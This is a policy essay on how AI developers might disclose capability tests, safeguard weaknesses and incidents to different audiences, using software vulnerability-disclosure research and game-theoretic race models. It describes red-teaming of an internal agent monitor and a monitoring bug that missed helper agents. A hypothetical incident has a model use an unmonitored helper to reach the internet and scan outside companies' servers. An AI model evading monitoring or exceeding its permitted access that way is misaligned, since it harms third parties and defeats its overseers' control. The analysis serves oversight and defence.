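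At the minimal level, a developer may give only a yes-or-no assurance about its test results. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the substantial level, the developer explains its methods, the size of its tests and the uncertainty in the results. The comprehensive level adds full internal reports and transcripts, which let an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor. The transcripts might also name specific pathogens or show how to get past a safeguard.

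For safeguards, an evaluator at the minimal level gets a list of the measures in place and the known vulnerabilities. At the substantial level, the evaluator learns how the filters work, how often they make mistakes, and the score at which they block a request. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator can test the filters directly and see the hostile prompts the developer used to train them.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these levels with different kinds of access to the model, from sending it questions to inspecting and changing its internal workings. They think developers could provide the middle combination today. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared details of how their safeguards work, including documented vulnerabilities, with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. For the most hazardous material, the developer could redact whatever is not essential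 to the result, or share biological details only with evaluators that have strong security.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of the company's own risk assessors or senior researchers. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach.

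Under this design, government officials would initially read the same report as the public. Evaluators would report serious problems to a senior employee responsible for safety and, if necessary, to the board or another oversight body. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would like evaluators to eventually be able to send a largely unredacted report to a government body if the company failed to act. They leave this out of their starting recommendations because developers might refuse to join a voluntary scheme that exposed them to regulators.

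### What the public would get

Charnock, Williams and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure about an embedded assessment. At the lowest level, the public does not learn that the assessment happened. This exposes no vulnerabilities or trade secrets and may make companies more willing to host evaluators, but companies face no public pressure to fix what the evaluators find. At the next level, the evaluators announce which company they visited, when and for what purpose. Readers may wrongly take the visit as a sign that the evaluators found no problems.

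A summary report adds the main findings, the evaluators' recommendations, and the limits on what they could see. Sensitive material is easier to remove from a summary than from a longer report, and a standard rating could let readers compare companies. But readers cannot check the evidence, and the company and evaluators may disagree about what to include. For example, a company might want to omit a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it revealed a serious weakness.

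A detailed report also gives the methods, the evidence and the open questions. Readers can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn how the evaluators found a problem. Detailed reports carry the greatest risk of exposing vulnerabilities and take the most work to prepare, which may discourage some companies.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information on narrow grounds, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Some developers might prefer an exit clause that let them block the findings and publish only the purpose and dates of the visit. A developer could use such a clause to withhold a detailed report when its findings were worst.

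A developer can report how many questions a test of dangerous capabilities asked, who marked the answers and how human experts did, all without publishing the test's contents. These details help readers judge the result and tell an attacker almost nothing about making a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It responds to reports that often gave outsiders too little information to judge how good the tests were. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite it as a way to describe tests more thoroughly without publishing information that creates a security risk.

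Such a standard is useful even if governments already have the details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three developers' reports with the standard, notes that several companies already share much of this information with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. A small audience may be enough to act on a danger but may miss flaws in a test's design. Fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

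Risk models are harder to divide. They break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate how likely each one is. A model of a cyberattack might start with finding a flaw and end with shutting down a power station. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed who should see such models. Participants favoured sharing the main insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters (the numbers attached to the steps) for trusted technical bodies. The numbers could be sensitive because an attacker might learn from them which step most often fails and how much AI would help with it.

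Workshop participants were less clear about whether to publish the structure of a model, meaning its steps and the links between them. Some thought the structure would often be more useful to others than the numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. But the paper also lists structural components among the things developers might share only with trusted bodies. The right choice probably depends on the scenario. Most security professionals already know the steps of an ordinary cyberattack, so publishing them would add little risk. Publishing the steps of a new route to a biological weapon would reveal the dangerous idea even without the numbers.

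### What developers have promised

Developers began making such promises before any law required them to. Kolt and his co-authors recount that several leading companies told the US government they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Some also promised to share information with governments and other companies, and to give the British government early or priority access to models for safety research. More recently, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's commitment is to a continuing arrangement, but neither commitment includes giving officials the evaluators' full findings.

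Voluntary promises are often too loose to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores cover risk management in general, not how well companies keep governments informed. But if a company promised to notify officials "as appropriate", nobody could show that it had broken the promise. California's law may encourage such vague wording, since the state can fine a large developer for breaking a promise in its own framework.

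Companies also hesitate to share information when no one else does. Kolt and his co-authors suggest that developers commit together to sharing and pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith.

### Where the designs differ

The proposals leave different people in charge of the details, and they disagree about competitors.

| Proposal | Who receives what | Who decides | When withheld details come out | Are rivals a permitted audience? |
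|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt | Government gets the most; other developers and outside experts get risks, incidents and safeguards | Fixed categories, with an unclear boundary | No date set | Yes, if they contribute |
| O'Brien and colleagues | The coordinator gets reports; defenders get the important ones | The coordinator | After defenders have had time to respond | Yes, as defenders |
| Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues | Evaluators get one of three levels of detail | The developer, guided by the EU Code of Practice | No date set | No |
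| Charnock, Williams and colleagues | Evaluators get access like that of senior staff; the public gets a detailed report | The evaluators, subject to narrow redactions by the developer | Reports at least quarterly; no date set for redacted passages | Only as readers of the public report |
| Jackson and colleagues | Trusted bodies get scenarios and numbers; others get the main insights | Depends on the recipient's clearance or legal mandate | No date set | Possibly, through a neutral body |

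A developer knows its own model best, but it has a commercial interest in what others learn, and it cannot see what its competitors have found. It may withhold a method that other companies have already discovered, or publish one that it wrongly believes to be common knowledge. A coordinator that reads every company's reports could better judge how much a disclosure would add to what others can already do. American state laws leave redaction to the developer, so no official has this role under them.

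Only O'Brien and colleagues include eventual public release in their proposal. Without a date or event that ends the secrecy, information may stay confidential long after it has stopped being dangerous, because nobody has a reason to review it.

The argument for telling competitors is strongest when they are likely to share a weakness, such as monitoring software that misses a certain kind of behaviour. The argument does not apply to capability results. Kolt and his co-authors would keep training methods from competitors but let them see evidence of dangerous capabilities. Withholding the methods stops competitors from copying the model, but they could still hurry to match it. Shevlane and colleagues sketched a more cautious policy, under which competitors would learn only that a model had passed a threshold.

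Anonymous reports would help less than in a larger industry, because so few companies train frontier models that competitors could often guess which one had reported an unusual capability. Kolt's rule of reciprocity also burdens the leading company most, since it has more to reveal than it can learn from the others.

### One report in several versions

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. The model completes 18 of 30 simulated break-ins, compared with 7 for its predecessor. The company's monitoring software records the model's own commands but not those of the helper agents it starts. One night the model uses a helper to reach the internet and scans the servers of three outside companies for five hours before an engineer notices and shuts it down.

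The fault in the monitoring software is realistic. During its assessment at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left such helpers' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in under 24 hours, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues.

No single proposal covers every audience for such a report. Combining them, and taking the cautious line on competitors, might produce these versions:

| Audience | Capability score | Safeguard weakness | Incident timeline |
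|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Both scores, the test method and relevant training details | What failed, how serious it is and when the company will repair it | The full sequence, with the names of the three companies |
| Evaluators inside the company | The tasks, full transcripts and a chance to repeat the test | The exact commands that avoided the monitor, so that they can test the repair | The original logs |
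| Owners of the scanned servers | Nothing beyond the public version | Nothing beyond the public version | When and how the model scanned their own servers |
| Rival developers | That a model has passed a set threshold | That monitors may miss helper agents | An anonymised outline, without details of the model |
| Public, before the repair | Nothing until release | That the company is repairing a safeguard | That an incident occurred, and whether it did any damage |
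| Public, after the repair | At release, both scores and an outline of the test | How the fault arose and how the company fixed it | The sequence of events, without the three companies' names |

In this example, the regulator does not get the most dangerous material, which is the commands that exploited the fault. An official does not need them to judge how serious the fault is or whether the company has dealt with it. Someone who stole the regulator's copy would learn about the fault but would still have to work out how to exploit it. The evaluators need the commands, but they can use them on the company's premises and leave them there.

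Information in one of the three columns can also reveal information in another. If the company published the full timeline before the repair, a careful reader would notice that an agent had worked undetected for five hours and infer that the monitor had a blind spot, so redacting the section on safeguards would achieve little. Whoever prepares the public version has to consider what readers can learn by combining its parts with each other and with other sources.

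It is hard to say when the repair is complete, because the developer might fix its own monitor within a day while competitors remained exposed for months. Publishing a full explanation at that point would help attackers find the same fault in the competitors' systems. A coordinator could ask the other companies to check their systems before publication, and set a deadline so that a slow company could not delay it indefinitely.

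A capability score has no repair to wait for before publication. The example sets publication at the model's release, as the state laws do, so the public might never see the score of a model that stayed inside the company.

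## Whether published findings help attackers

An attacker can learn from a published report that something is possible, how to do it, or where a particular target is weak. The same information may help one attacker but not another, depending on what each lacks.

Suppose a developer reports that its model can find unknown flaws in web browsers. Knowing that this is possible matters mostly to governments and companies that could build such a model. Publishing the prompts that brought out the ability would help less skilled people with access to a similar model, though an expert might have worked the prompts out alone. Publishing a gap in one company's misuse filter would help anyone who can use the filtered model, until the company fixes it.

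The documents that the state laws require can contain all of this, in different amounts.

| Public document | That something is possible | How to do it | Where a target is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A little, from the dangers the developer plans for | Rarely | Sometimes, from its description of safeguards |
| Transparency report | Yes, from capability results | Only if it includes prompts, transcripts or detailed test methods | Sometimes, from tests of the safeguards |
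| Audit report (Illinois) | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the auditor describes gaps in the company's controls |
| Voluntary account of an incident | Yes | If it gives the sequence of actions in detail | Yes, until the company repairs the fault |

The statutes require only summaries of test results, so attackers mostly learn from the mandatory disclosures that something is possible, a risk Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

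### When publication does more for defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Two master's students at Brown University recreated the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research.

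"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) begins with what attackers would know without the publication, which it calls counterfactual possession. An attacker who could discover a finding independently, or get it from another attacker, gains little from reading it. The paper rejects the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same result, because every researcher could say so. It advises researchers to ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. A frontier developer whose competitors are close behind could make the same excuse.

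Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. The people who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. An original insight helps strong teams that had just missed it, working code helps people with little skill, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

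The framework's factors for defenders are whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people, on hearing of it, would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

By these tests, publication is easier to justify for software flaws than for findings in other fields. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. In contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped countries make nuclear bombs but would not have helped anyone build better shelters.

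Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI would often resemble the harder cases, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it on every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. Large technology companies that have to defend against such misuse employ many AI researchers, so they might learn about the danger without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

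Their examples were fake text and fake voices, but the capability results that worry legislators now concern other risks, such as hacking and biological viruses. For hacking, their framework usually favours disclosure once the software's maker has had time to write a patch. The case for disclosure is weaker for viruses, which may have no vaccine. A developer that treated both kinds of result alike would probably disclose too little about hacking or too much about viruses.

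### What attackers did after people published software flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They recorded the traffic reaching 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched this traffic against the signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen software flaws. Some of the flaws were secret at the time, others were public but had no patch, and the rest had a patch.

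Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of publishing a flaw by comparing how attacks changed on public flaws and on flaws that stayed secret, some of which attackers were already using. By this estimate, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but nearly all of that increase came from three comparisons, all ending in January 2003. The average effect across the other five was about zero. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws put the increase at only about 0.11 attacks a day, which is small relative to the uncertainty in the underlying figures.

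The estimates for patches also differ. The simple comparison shows attacks falling by 0.48 a day when a known flaw gets a patch, while the regression shows them rising by 0.17. When Arora and colleagues also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, they found that attacks peak soon after publication and then decline, and that patching a known flaw reduces them. They also found that a patch can inform attackers. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker repaired. The first attack came on average 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but after 16 days if the flaw and its patch were published together.

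Honeypots catch attackers who try every computer they can find, but miss those who target one company, who may be more likely to attack a frontier developer.

Publishing a flaw also puts pressure on the software's maker to fix it. According to Arora and colleagues, an earlier study by Arora, Telang, Krishnan and Yang found that companies released patches sooner when flaws became public early, and were quicker to patch flaws disclosed by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates such reports. In a theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a disclosure deadline can push the maker to release a patch sooner.

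Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that discoverers made public immediately with flaws that discoverers first reported to the software's maker or security companies. After immediate public disclosure, the first attack was likely to come earlier, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same.

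In their summary for LSE Business Review, they write that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They infer that attackers moved on because security staff had put countermeasures in place earlier, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. But they found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were being disclosed at once, possibly because attackers waited until security staff were overstretched.

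Both studies concern publications that revealed specific software weaknesses, which somebody could usually fix. They are a fair guide to the effects of reporting safeguard weaknesses that a developer can fix. Neither measured what happens when attackers learn only that something is possible.

### Time to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Defenders now worry that AI has cut the time they have to install a patch. Security companies publish several measures of this time. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated the 2025 average at minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), meaning that attackers typically struck before a patch existed. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European cybersecurity law, uses a public dataset called the Zero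 Day Clock. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, analysed the security company VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, and Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted serious flaws that attackers had used.

| Source | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher; Help Net Security | Mean days to exploitation | 63 (2018) | −7 (2025) |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median days from disclosure to first exploit | 771 (2018) | 0 (2025 to mid-2026) |
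| Garrity | Median days from publication to known exploitation | 120 (2025) | 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Garrity | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) |

Most of the measures suggest that attacks are getting faster, but a median of zero days and a median of 80 days cannot describe the same set of flaws. Part of the difference may come from how analysts group the flaws. Grouping by year of disclosure automatically makes recent years look fast, because a flaw published in 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 is not yet in the data. Garrity instead grouped flaws by when VulnCheck added them to its list, regardless of their age.

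The available dates are unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For most of them, the exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 of the flaws had dates that fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch. Only 15.7% of the flaws had any dated evidence of a patch. In a first version of the measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code.

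Even if attackers have become faster, publication may not be the reason. Someone who exploits a flaw a week before it is announced did not learn about it from the announcement, so a negative average is better evidence that attackers find or buy flaws than that they read reports. *Certifying Ghosts* also cautions that the dataset does not prove that AI caused the change, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

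Garrity's count of flaws exploited soon after publication has been fairly steady. Attackers exploited about 200 within 31 days in the first half of 2026, close to his 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. Rapid7's figure, which doubled, covers a different period and only serious flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) offers one reason why cheaper discovery may not mean proportionally more attacks, which is that attackers with stolen passwords don't need a new flaw. It cites Verizon figures in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 22%.

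AI changes what attackers can do with a report. Anthropic gave two of its models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed, and asked the models to write working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Someone with a model like the newer one may need to know only roughly where a program is weak, because the model can work out the rest. This brings less skilled people into what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Some more skilled people leave the zone, because they could use the same model to find the flaw before anyone published it.

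### How long a weakness stays open

The numbers in this example are invented. A few attackers know of a weakness that the public does not, and they exploit it once a month. If it stays unpublished and nobody fixes it for six months, there are 6 attacks. If somebody publishes it, attackers exploit it ten times a month, but the developer fixes it in a week, so there are about 2.5 attacks. If the developer cannot fix it for six months after publication, there are 60 attacks in that time.

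| | Attacks per month | Months until the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Published, quick fix | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Published, no fix in six months | 10 | 6 | 60 |

Publication reduces the total number of attacks only if it shortens the exposure by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attacks. If the rate rises tenfold, the developer has about 18 days to end the exposure before publication becomes the worse choice.

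Slow users can undo the benefit of a quick fix. If half of them install it after a week and the other half after three months, attackers still have half their targets for most of that time, and the total number of attacks rises from 2.5 to about 16. A private report could also lead to fewer attacks than publication. If a researcher tells only the developer, and the developer fixes the weakness within a month, there is 1 attack. So the example supports immediate publication only where a developer would otherwise ignore the problem.

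It also treats all attackers as equally dangerous. The few who know a secret weakness may be spies who want to stay unnoticed, and publication could reveal it to people who want to do as much damage as they can.

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can correct a filter for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update, and can watch for attempts to use the published weakness. If the weakness is a single gap in a filter, a hosted model is close to the case with 2.5 attacks. If the weakness is more general, the developer might block the exact wording of a published trick for getting past its safeguards while variations on it kept working, and the total would then be closer to 60.

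A developer that has released a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, cannot recall the copies. It can publish a safer version, but the attacker would have to install it and will keep the old one instead. Ordinary software is different because the potential victim installs the patch and wants it. The exposure from an open-weight model also doesn't end after six months, so at the same rate there would be 120 attacks in a year.

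But publication may increase attacks less than tenfold in this case. People who have the weights can test the safeguards on their own computers for as long as they like, so more of them would find the weakness without help. If publication raised the rate only from 1 attack a month to 1.5, there would be 9 attacks over six months instead of 6. Publication could still be worthwhile if it led others to act, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Its value would then depend on how long those companies need to change their screening.

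### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had to decide how much to publish about this dangerous capability. It did not release the model to the public. Instead, Project Glasswing would let a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use it to find flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, the first it had issued for a model it was not selling.

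The technical post by Carlini and colleagues gives a good deal of evidence for the claim. It compares the model's scores with those of earlier models and outlines how the team ran its tests. It also reports the cost of some searches, including less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD. It explains some flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all the others because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

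Readers could therefore learn that the capability existed and roughly how Anthropic had tested for it, but very little about where any particular program was still weak. Perhaps the most useful detail for another developer was that Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues write that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company or state with a strong coding programme could conclude that it needed no special method to get the same result. At least one competitor probably did not need this information. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

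Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the missing details make some of their claims hard to verify. They hired professional security contractors to check the model's reports by hand. The contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic commitments for some flaws and exploits that they could not yet describe.

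A commitment of this kind uses a hash function, in this case SHA-3, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can quickly compute the string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string. Changing one word of the document changes the string completely. Anthropic wrote a document about each flaw and published only its string. It promised to replace the string with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after telling the people responsible for the software. Readers can then compute the string themselves, and if it matches the published one, they know that Anthropic had exactly that document in April.

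Attackers learn almost nothing from the string, unless the document is so short or predictable that they could guess its text and test the guess. A commitment proves when a document was written but not that its claims are true, so readers cannot tell whether the flaw is real or serious until the document appears. Commitments also let everybody see which promises are still outstanding. In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger with 1,611 commitments. Garrity reported in July that Anthropic had added nothing to it since, and that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines. He sells security data and is openly sceptical of the publicity around Glasswing, but anyone can check this kind of complaint against the ledger.

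Developers could use commitments for their safety reports too. A company that redacts a test result could publish a hash of the full text and release the text once the problem is fixed or a set time has passed. The public could then use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the unredacted version, which the state laws already require developers to keep.

Anthropic later published more, including the post *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). By August it was giving more defenders access to the successor model (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

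### Exploitation after Glasswing

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, although Mitra and Ransbotham's results might suggest that attackers would take advantage of such a busy period.

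The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell from 1.4% before the launch to about 0.5% after it. Much of this drop reflects a large increase in disclosed flaws rather than a gain in security, since the number exploited stayed about the same. That steady number is more informative than the share, and it suggests that companies can publish many more flaws without a matching rise in attacks if they repair them at the usual speed.

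The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules. Mosk also cannot observe whether users installed the fixes. The firms mostly published flaws in their own products, which they could repair. A developer that publishes a capability result has no such control over the software, laboratories or people its model might threaten.

Garrity traced 126 published flaws to Anthropic's own findings and found that attackers had exploited one. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws published in that half-year. Many of these flaws are recent, so attackers may yet exploit more of them.

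The one exploited flaw is not evidence that anyone used Anthropic's report. The attackers could have read the public entry for the flaw, studied the patch or found the flaw themselves, and Garrity does not say how they learned of it. It would generally be hard to tell whether an attacker had used a developer's safety report, because a break-in seldom leaves traces of what the attacker had read.

### Data that would settle the question

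Researchers would first need reliable dates for when a weakness was found, reported to the developer, fixed, published and first exploited. Some of these dates are missing even for ordinary software. None of the 3,758 exploited flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied had a public date for when the maker learned of the problem. An AI developer could record all these dates for weaknesses in its own safeguards and publish the dates once each weakness was fixed.

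Developers of hosted models also have the requests that people send, so they could count attempts to exploit a weakness in the weeks before and after publication and check whether the later attempts copied the published wording. A sharp rise in copies would be good evidence of marginal uplift. If attempts were already common and hardly changed, attackers probably learned little from the report. A stronger test would be to publish details of weaknesses that several developers had already repaired, each after a randomly chosen delay. Differences in the number of attempts would then be due to the timing of publication, and the attempts would fail against the repaired models.

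Nobody has such records for open-weight models, because people run them on their own computers. Researchers could set up decoy services like Arora and colleagues' honeypots, but these would attract people looking for easy targets and miss those working privately. Incident reports could fill some of the gap if investigators asked what an attacker had read beforehand, but the state laws don't require reports to include this.

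Evidence about reports that only show what is possible will be the hardest to get. If a government started a weapons programme because of a published capability result, no developer's logs would show it. Outsiders might learn the reason only years later, from archives or from people who had worked on the programme.

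## What game theory says about revealing capabilities to rivals

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to study the fear that a company will cut its testing short after reading about a stronger rival. In these models, several teams race to develop a dangerous technology, and the researchers calculate how much care the teams take when they know more or less about one another. The models cannot predict what a particular company or government will do, but they show the conditions under which disclosure makes a race more dangerous.

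Much of the later work builds on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). They found that the risk of disaster in the model can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, and they called this an information hazard.

### How the race works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

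Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. A less capable team, at 0.6, can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.3. The weaker team then builds its AI first, with a 70% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Giving up all precautions is worth at most 1 point of capability, which can easily decide a race if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but matters much less if they range from 0 to 4.

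Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations, which differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth e × s, so the team gains ε × e × s/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI would then be less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(e × n), up to the maximum of 1.

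When each team knows only its own capability, x, more capable teams choose more safety. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by making its rare wins more dangerous, while a strong team would endanger a win it can probably have anyway. With two teams, suppose each chooses s = k × x for some fixed k. If a team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − k) more capable. Its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k) × μ), and each extra win is worth e × k × x. In exchange, it loses ε times its existing chance of winning, x/μ. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so k = 1/(1 + e).

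When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can raise its safety until these two amounts are equal, at s = Δ/e. Above that level, the second team would do better by overtaking.

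Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster. The risks in this table are for two teams.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety with n teams (at most 1) | Risk, two teams, small μ | Risk, two teams, larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ / (e × n) | 1 − μ/(2e), if μ is below 2e | 0 |
| Their own capability | x / (1 + e × (n − 1)) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), if μ is below 1 + e | (1 + e)² / (3μ²) |
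| Everybody's capability | Δ / e | 1 − μ/(3e), if μ is below e | e(3μ − e) / (3μ²) |

### Two cases with opposite results

Two bitter rivals (e = 1) are safer keeping their capabilities private when the race depends mostly on skill (μ = 4), but two milder rivals (e = 0.5) are safer publishing them when the race depends mostly on cutting corners (μ = 0.5).

| What the two teams know | Risk at e = 1, μ = 4 | Risk at e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
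|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Everybody's capability | 22.9% | 66.7% |

With the bitter rivals and private knowledge, a team cuts corners only if its own capability is below 2. The more capable team wins, so a risky win requires both teams to be below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. The average risk in those races is one third, so the overall risk is 8.3%. With public knowledge, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is within 1 point, however capable they both are. That happens in about 44% of races, and the risk in those races averages about 52%.

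This also explains why secrecy helps more as skill becomes more important. If μ doubles to 8, both teams are weak a quarter as often, and the risk under private knowledge falls from 8.3% to 2.1%. Near-ties become about half as common, so the risk under public knowledge falls only from 22.9% to 12%.

In the second case, the teams are so weak compared with what they could gain by cutting corners that races are dangerous whether capabilities are public or private. But the loser gets half the value of a rival's success, so a team that knows it is well behind would rather let the leader win safely than overtake it recklessly. The leader knows this and can take more precautions. If the capabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 when they are public but only 0.27 when they are private, because it then has to guard against a rival of any strength. If the capabilities are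 0.4 and 0.35, making them public lowers the leader's safety level from 0.27 to 0.1. On average, publicity makes races safer in this case, because it raises safety more when the gap is large than it lowers it when the teams are close.

In the model, with two teams and enmity e = 0.5, sharing information is safer until μ, the importance of capability, reaches about 1.67, and secrecy is safer beyond that. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

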